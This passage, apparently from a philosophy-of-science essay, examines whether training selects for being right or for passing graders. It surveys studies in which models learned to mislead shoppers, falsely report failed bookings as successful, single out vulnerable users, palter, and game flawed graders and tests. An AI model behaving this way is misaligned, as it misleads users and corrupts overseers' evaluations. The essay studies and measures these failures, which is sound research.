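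In the first version, ratings rose during training while the value of the advice fell. A model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. A model trained on the later ratings told the customer that none did.

Two hundred people then tried versions of both chatbots. They gave one rating out of 5 immediately and another after learning whether their purchase met their requirement.

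| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers scored 0 for the value of their decision if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. On average, therefore, people who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing. But users' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so someone who saw only those ratings could hardly have told which one to trust.

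The human part of the study compares two trained chatbots, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the model before either kind of training. It does show that people failed to notice the difference between the two at the time. The remedy works only where someone can find out what happened or simulate it. In training, a language model simulated the outcomes, which is cheaper than using real purchases. But a simulation of a toll road over ten years would be much less reliable than one of a customer unpacking a television.

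*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar changes in language that can mislead without stating anything false. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means saying true things in order to mislead. On political questions these increases were modest, between about 4% and 10%. Quoting the contractor's forecast without mentioning that it was withdrawn would be paltering, setting aside the question of intent.

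### Training on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and that models in products have already done so. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from paid annotators' verdicts. A developer can give annotators instructions, sources and more time. Users click a button while busy with something else, and they often want a particular answer, as the GPT-4o episode suggests.

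One of the critics had already studied the effects of training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Before this training, the model was a safety-trained chatbot that behaved well in nearly all these situations.

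When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged only them. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the behaviour.

These users were played by language models, and the researchers had designed the situations to reward bad behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report from Meta, covers real users. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in every thousand. Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a different weight in different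 versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the larger weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without the hearts reward, and the version with the smaller weight received 9.7% more.

Training for more hearts lowered scores for helpfulness and safety in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The reward model also sometimes marked down justified refusals. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began to end its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a harmless form of selection for passing, because anyone can notice it. Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety rather than how often users believed something false, so their results can't show whether wrong answers became more convincing.

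### Rewarding changes of mind

Studies of political persuasion come closer to measuring belief. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models meant to persuade them. For some of the models, the researchers trained a reward model on how much people had changed their minds in earlier conversations, then used it to choose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points for the open models tested and by about 0.6 points for the commercial ones.

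The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. When their methods made models more persuasive, the claims became less accurate. Persuasive models tended to pack more factual claims into a conversation, and a person talking to one has little time to check them. This pattern resembles the invented statistics in the reading experiment, with two differences. Here the models were instructed to persuade, and the reward model chose among finished replies instead of changing the model that wrote them.

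Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 835 Americans, who read short political texts. A model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed people's attitudes more than an earlier version did. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had been more persuasive than the other, added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with no significant gain from imitation and a clear gain from using a reward model. The studies differed in many ways, including the amount of data and whether people read a text or held a conversation, so differences in method may explain the disagreement.

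Neither study measured whether people accepted wrong answers to factual questions, but the pension fund could measure this on a small scale. Before switching to an updated document model, it could run both versions on documents about old toll roads whose outcomes it knows and ask analysts who don't know the outcomes to judge the conclusions. The fund would learn little from approval alone, but if the analysts accepted 16 of 40 wrong conclusions from the old version and 26 of 40 from the new one, it would know that its review had become less reliable, even if the new version was right more often.

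## When being right is the way to pass

Training made the model more accurate in the repaired reading experiment because right answers tended to earn more reward. The truth of those answers is therefore part of how selection explains the model's success, which is a problem for anyone who offers selection as an alternative to truth.

Suppose a program recalculates every total in a toll-road report and rejects any that is off by even a cent. A developer trains the document model on these results until its totals are nearly always right. Selection explains why the model now adds correctly, but that explanation depends on the fact that correct totals passed and incorrect ones didn't, so in Sober's terms there was selection for being right.

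Van Fraassen could accept this, since he denied only that success requires truth about unobservable things. So selection and truth can both explain a model's success where the grader can tell whether a claim is right. They are rival explanations for the remaining claims, where being right helps a model pass only if it affects the grader's verdict.

### Van der Merwe's argument that the world does the selecting

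In criticising Wray, van der Merwe makes a similar point about science:

1. Scientists' selection practices explain why theories succeed.
2. The external physical world explains those practices.
3. So the external physical world explains why theories succeed.

He takes the first premise from the selectionists without defending it. The premise is easier to defend for trained models, because a developer can compare a model before and after training.

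Van der Merwe directs the second premise against Wray, who traces scientists' practices to their interests, goals and shared standards. He replies that one standard isn't optional, since scientists must choose theories mainly by testing what they imply about the physical world. He compares them to a court, which may consider witnesses but must follow the DNA evidence. He also cites Psillos, who says that physicists abandoned the theory that vortices carry the planets because it conflicted with the planets' observed motions, not because Newton had new interests.

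His main evidence is a contrast with art, which has no such standard. The art world has celebrated an unaltered bottle rack and a piece of music made up of four and a half minutes of silence. He says the standards of science have stayed mostly stable for three hundred years, which would be surprising if scientists could set them as they pleased.

Stability is weak evidence for this, because a reward model's preferences don't change once its developers stop training it, yet they come from human tastes. The vortex example is more convincing because it identifies a fact that changed scientists' verdict. Van der Merwe also argues that scientists who gave up testing would no longer be doing science, but that is partly a matter of definition.

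The conclusion follows only if the facts that explain the selection are the facts the theories are about. As van der Merwe intends, it also favors neither realists nor van Fraassen, since the relevant part of the world might include electrons or only what people can observe.

We can apply the argument to a trained model by asking whether the grader's verdict would change if the facts changed and the model's output stayed the same. If someone alters a digit in the toll-road file, the string search will reject a quotation it used to accept. If someone deletes the contractor's withdrawal on page 412, the hurried analyst will reach the same verdict. The second premise is therefore true of the string search but false of the analyst on this point.

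### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker comes closest to guaranteeing that whatever passes is right. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, people write a mathematical statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks.

In November 2026, AI helped produce a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. A critic objected that the proof relied on a trivially true condition, and so had established only something like "*x* equals *x*". *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers that a trivial step doesn't invalidate a proof. A proof that 5 = 2 + 3 can include a trivial condition and still be valid. The final statement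 is what matters, and here it is the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's public library, with no extra assumptions.

The same paper separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking program works properly, and whether the formal statement matches what people meant. The kernel directly checks only the first. The second is a real concern because, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean has had a bug that could let through an invalid proof. Running independent checkers on the same proof, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, greatly reduces this risk.

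The third is harder to automate. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a translation that uses natural numbers where the original problem meant integers. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in the natural numbers, so the change can make a statement false or trivial without a casual reader noticing.

*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a machine-checked result in geometry, shows how people can look for such errors. At first, the proof assumed some published results. The team had an AI agent spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible, or to refute one of the assumptions. The agent found two faulty assumptions. One accurately translated a published claim that was wrong, and the other didn't match its source. The team corrected both, then began replacing the assumptions with formal proofs.

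When a program does the translating, mistakes can be common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports on a system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. For the toll road, a proof checker could certify that the tolls will cover the debt if traffic grows by 2% a year, but not that traffic will grow by 2%.

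### Program tests and the ceiling on right answers

Tests of computer programs depend on the facts less completely. A program that goes wrong only on inputs the tests don't try will pass.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. They generated at least 200 programs per task on one set of coding problems and 50 on another, then ran those that passed the ordinary tests through much larger hidden test suites. The programs that had passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when weaker models had written them. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by a strong one, however many attempts they made. When the researchers subtracted points for submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer.

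*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *τ* the share of right attempts that pass, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass. Suppose a model makes *N* independent attempts and submits one at random from those that pass.

1. An attempt is right and passes with probability *τp*.
2. An attempt passes, whether right or wrong, with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*).
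3. At least one of the *N* attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*.
4. An attempt that has passed is right with probability *τp*/*s*.
5. So the model submits a right answer with probability (*τp*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

As *N* grows, the last factor approaches 1, and the result approaches *τp*/*s*. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If a model is right 20% of the time and the tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, ten attempts will include a correct program 89% of the time. But the model will submit a correct one only 69% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 71%.

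The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. The table assumes that every right program passes.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Ceiling if no wrong programs pass | Ceiling if 1% of wrong programs pass | Ceiling if 10% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

A test suite that works very well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. If 0.5% of wrong answers pass, fewer than 5% of passes are false on a problem where one attempt in ten passes, but about half are false on a problem where one in a hundred does. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) concludes that a pass that took many attempts deserves more suspicion.

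Better models help less than one might expect. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of coding problems that a wrong program is more likely to pass if a more capable model wrote it. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs, so its passes are still more often right.

Tests also reject right answers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from a collection used to train coding models. In 1,091 of them, at least one of two AI auditors upheld a finding that the tests rejected a valid solution. The auditors had to support each finding by running an alternative solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the benchmark's earlier version, some because the tests required behaviour that wasn't in the instructions. Rejecting right answers doesn't lower the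 ceiling on a model's performance much, but it can teach the model to guess what the test-writer wanted.

### Judges and hurried readers

An AI judge only reads the answer, so its verdict depends more on how the answer looks. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison of two checkers on the same maths problems. The rule-based checker, which compared final answers with a key, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a model were right 20% of the time, all the answers the rule-based checker accepted would be right, but only 38% of those the judge accepted would be.

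AI judges also often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

A hurried reader can be an even weaker check. In the disputed reading experiment, people with three minutes per question accepted about 70% of wrong answers after the model had trained on the general reward model. If half of the answers were right, their overall error rate implies that they accepted about 74% of right ones. If a model is right 20% of the time and someone keeps asking it until such a reader accepts an answer, the accepted answer would be right about 21% of the time.

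This ordering depends on the claim as well as the grader. The hurried analyst can reliably tell whether a report is in English, for example, and a proof checker can't be used to assess whether a contractor is trustworthy.

### What decides which trait training selects

A limit on filtering doesn't necessarily limit training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with a grader that makes random mistakes. Let *J* be the share of right answers the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In their equations, training makes right answers more common if *J* is above zero and rarer if *J* is below zero, and has no consistent effect if *J* is zero. When they trained a model to write Python with deliberately corrupted grades, its accuracy rose if *J* was above roughly zero and fell if *J* was below that.

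If *J* is even slightly positive, their model predicts that training will eventually make almost all answers right, because the trained model can't learn anything from the grader's random mistakes. But a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time. That program earns as much reward as a right one, so training does not favour the right one. For training to favour being right, the grader has to distinguish right answers from the most plausible wrong ones, not only from wrong answers on average.

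The model must also be able to give the right answer. Rad and colleagues point out that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. In the original reading experiment, the model couldn't see most of the story, so even a perfect grader would have had few right answers to reward. The document model has a better chance of giving the right answer, provided it reads as far as page 412.

When a grader accepts both right answers and certain wrong ones, what a model learns depends largely on which are easier to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using graders with various flaws. Moderate random grading mistakes slowed learning but made little difference in the end. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word and still did most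 of the arithmetic correctly. When the grader accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stalled at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader.

Both flaws let the model pass without doing arithmetic. The outcomes differed because the model already associated "python" with a way of answering that produced wrong sums. The researchers found that a flaw does the most damage when the model already triggers it fairly often and gains a lot of reward by doing so. The grader's overall error rate before training poorly predicted the damage, because a flaw that wrongly accepts very few answers at first can still ruin a model that learns to produce more of those answers.

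Flaws in real tests may be less harmful than these artificial ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small model on 250 Python tasks. Half the copies were graded by the original tests, about three per task, and half by about a hundred additional tests per task. Over 400 training steps, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the additional ones rejected, and about 48% of the rewards went to code that really was wrong. Yet the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks.

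The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the models had written the same kinds of wrong program before it began. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. That is reassuring, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training was short. A more capable model might find weaknesses in the tests that these models never encountered.

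### When one of two answers can't be checked

Many real tasks have a checkable answer and an uncheckable one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which is easy to confirm, or it could answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can generally confirm.

Suppose the developer gives a reward of *b* for every "correct", without checking it, and *r* for every "buggy" with a working example. If the model's examples work with probability *p*, then on a buggy program the honest answer, "buggy", gets *pr* on average, and bluffing with "correct" gets *b*. Training should therefore favour honesty when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. In seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths questions as well as programs, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with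 *pr*/*b* above 1. Six of the settings had a lower value of *pr*/*b* at which honesty collapsed in every run.

The rule is only a first approximation, because models get better at finding examples as they train. On the logic task, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker eventually recovered, giving the honest answer 68% to 85% of the time. The researchers also tried rewarding the honest answer at random, with the same average reward at the start. Unlike the checker, the random rewards didn't favor improvement, and all four of those runs collapsed. But rewarding models too much for finding bugs also did harm. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

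The pension fund would face the same choice if it trained the document model to look for withdrawn forecasts. "Yes, on page 412" is easy to check, but checking "there are none" would require reading the whole file. If the model can find a withdrawal 60% of the time when there is one, and a confirmed find earns 1 point, an unchecked "there are none" should earn less than 0.6.

After honesty collapsed on one version of the logic task, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, using a probe they had fitted before training. The model had access to the fact and could answer the question correctly, but the reward favoured saying something else.

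### Whether accuracy carries over to tasks nobody can check

Training on quotations and sums may select for being right about them, but the fund wants to know whether it also improves the model's conclusions. Researchers can test this only on tasks where they have some way to judge the answers, even if the training grader didn't. Their results therefore don't cover tasks that nobody can check.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, changing only the prompts and the reward. Training on maths problems with an automatic answer checker raised its score on a maths test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training included almost no programming. On difficult open-ended requests, an AI judge preferred its replies to those of an early version of GPT-4 in 64.2% of cases,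 up from 26.5%.

But training on ordinary conversations, with a reward model that was given no reference answers, raised that last figure to 79.4% and improved maths almost as much as training with the answer checker had. So a reward for approval can also make a model more accurate, at least when the reward model has learned to reward good reasoning. The result for open-ended requests is hard to interpret because the judge compared replies by preference rather than accuracy. On a test of difficult science questions, training on maths left the score unchanged at 43.4%.

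Some evidence suggests that models can also carry over a sense of how likely they are to be right. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), researchers sampled ten answers to each of many school maths problems and trained models to state a confidence that matched the share of those answers that were right. On multiple-choice science questions, which were not part of this training, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 71% for one model and 33% for another. Both also answered more questions correctly.

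The strongest evidence on the other side concerns admitting ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 answerable maths problems. They then gave the models problems missing essential information and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The training had made the models much less willing to admit ignorance, even outside mathematics. One 7-billion-parameter model admitted it on only 8% of unanswerable word problems and 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

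The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, though its accuracy on ordinary maths tests fell by up to 7 points. The smallest model barely improved on the word problems, declining only 4%.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because all of the answerable questions in the evaluation were about maths, and a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. But both results suggest that models can apply habits learned on checked tasks to other tasks, and that the habit depends on which cases the training includes. If the pension fund wants the document model to flag files that don't settle whether the tolls will cover the debt, it should include some of those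 files in the training.
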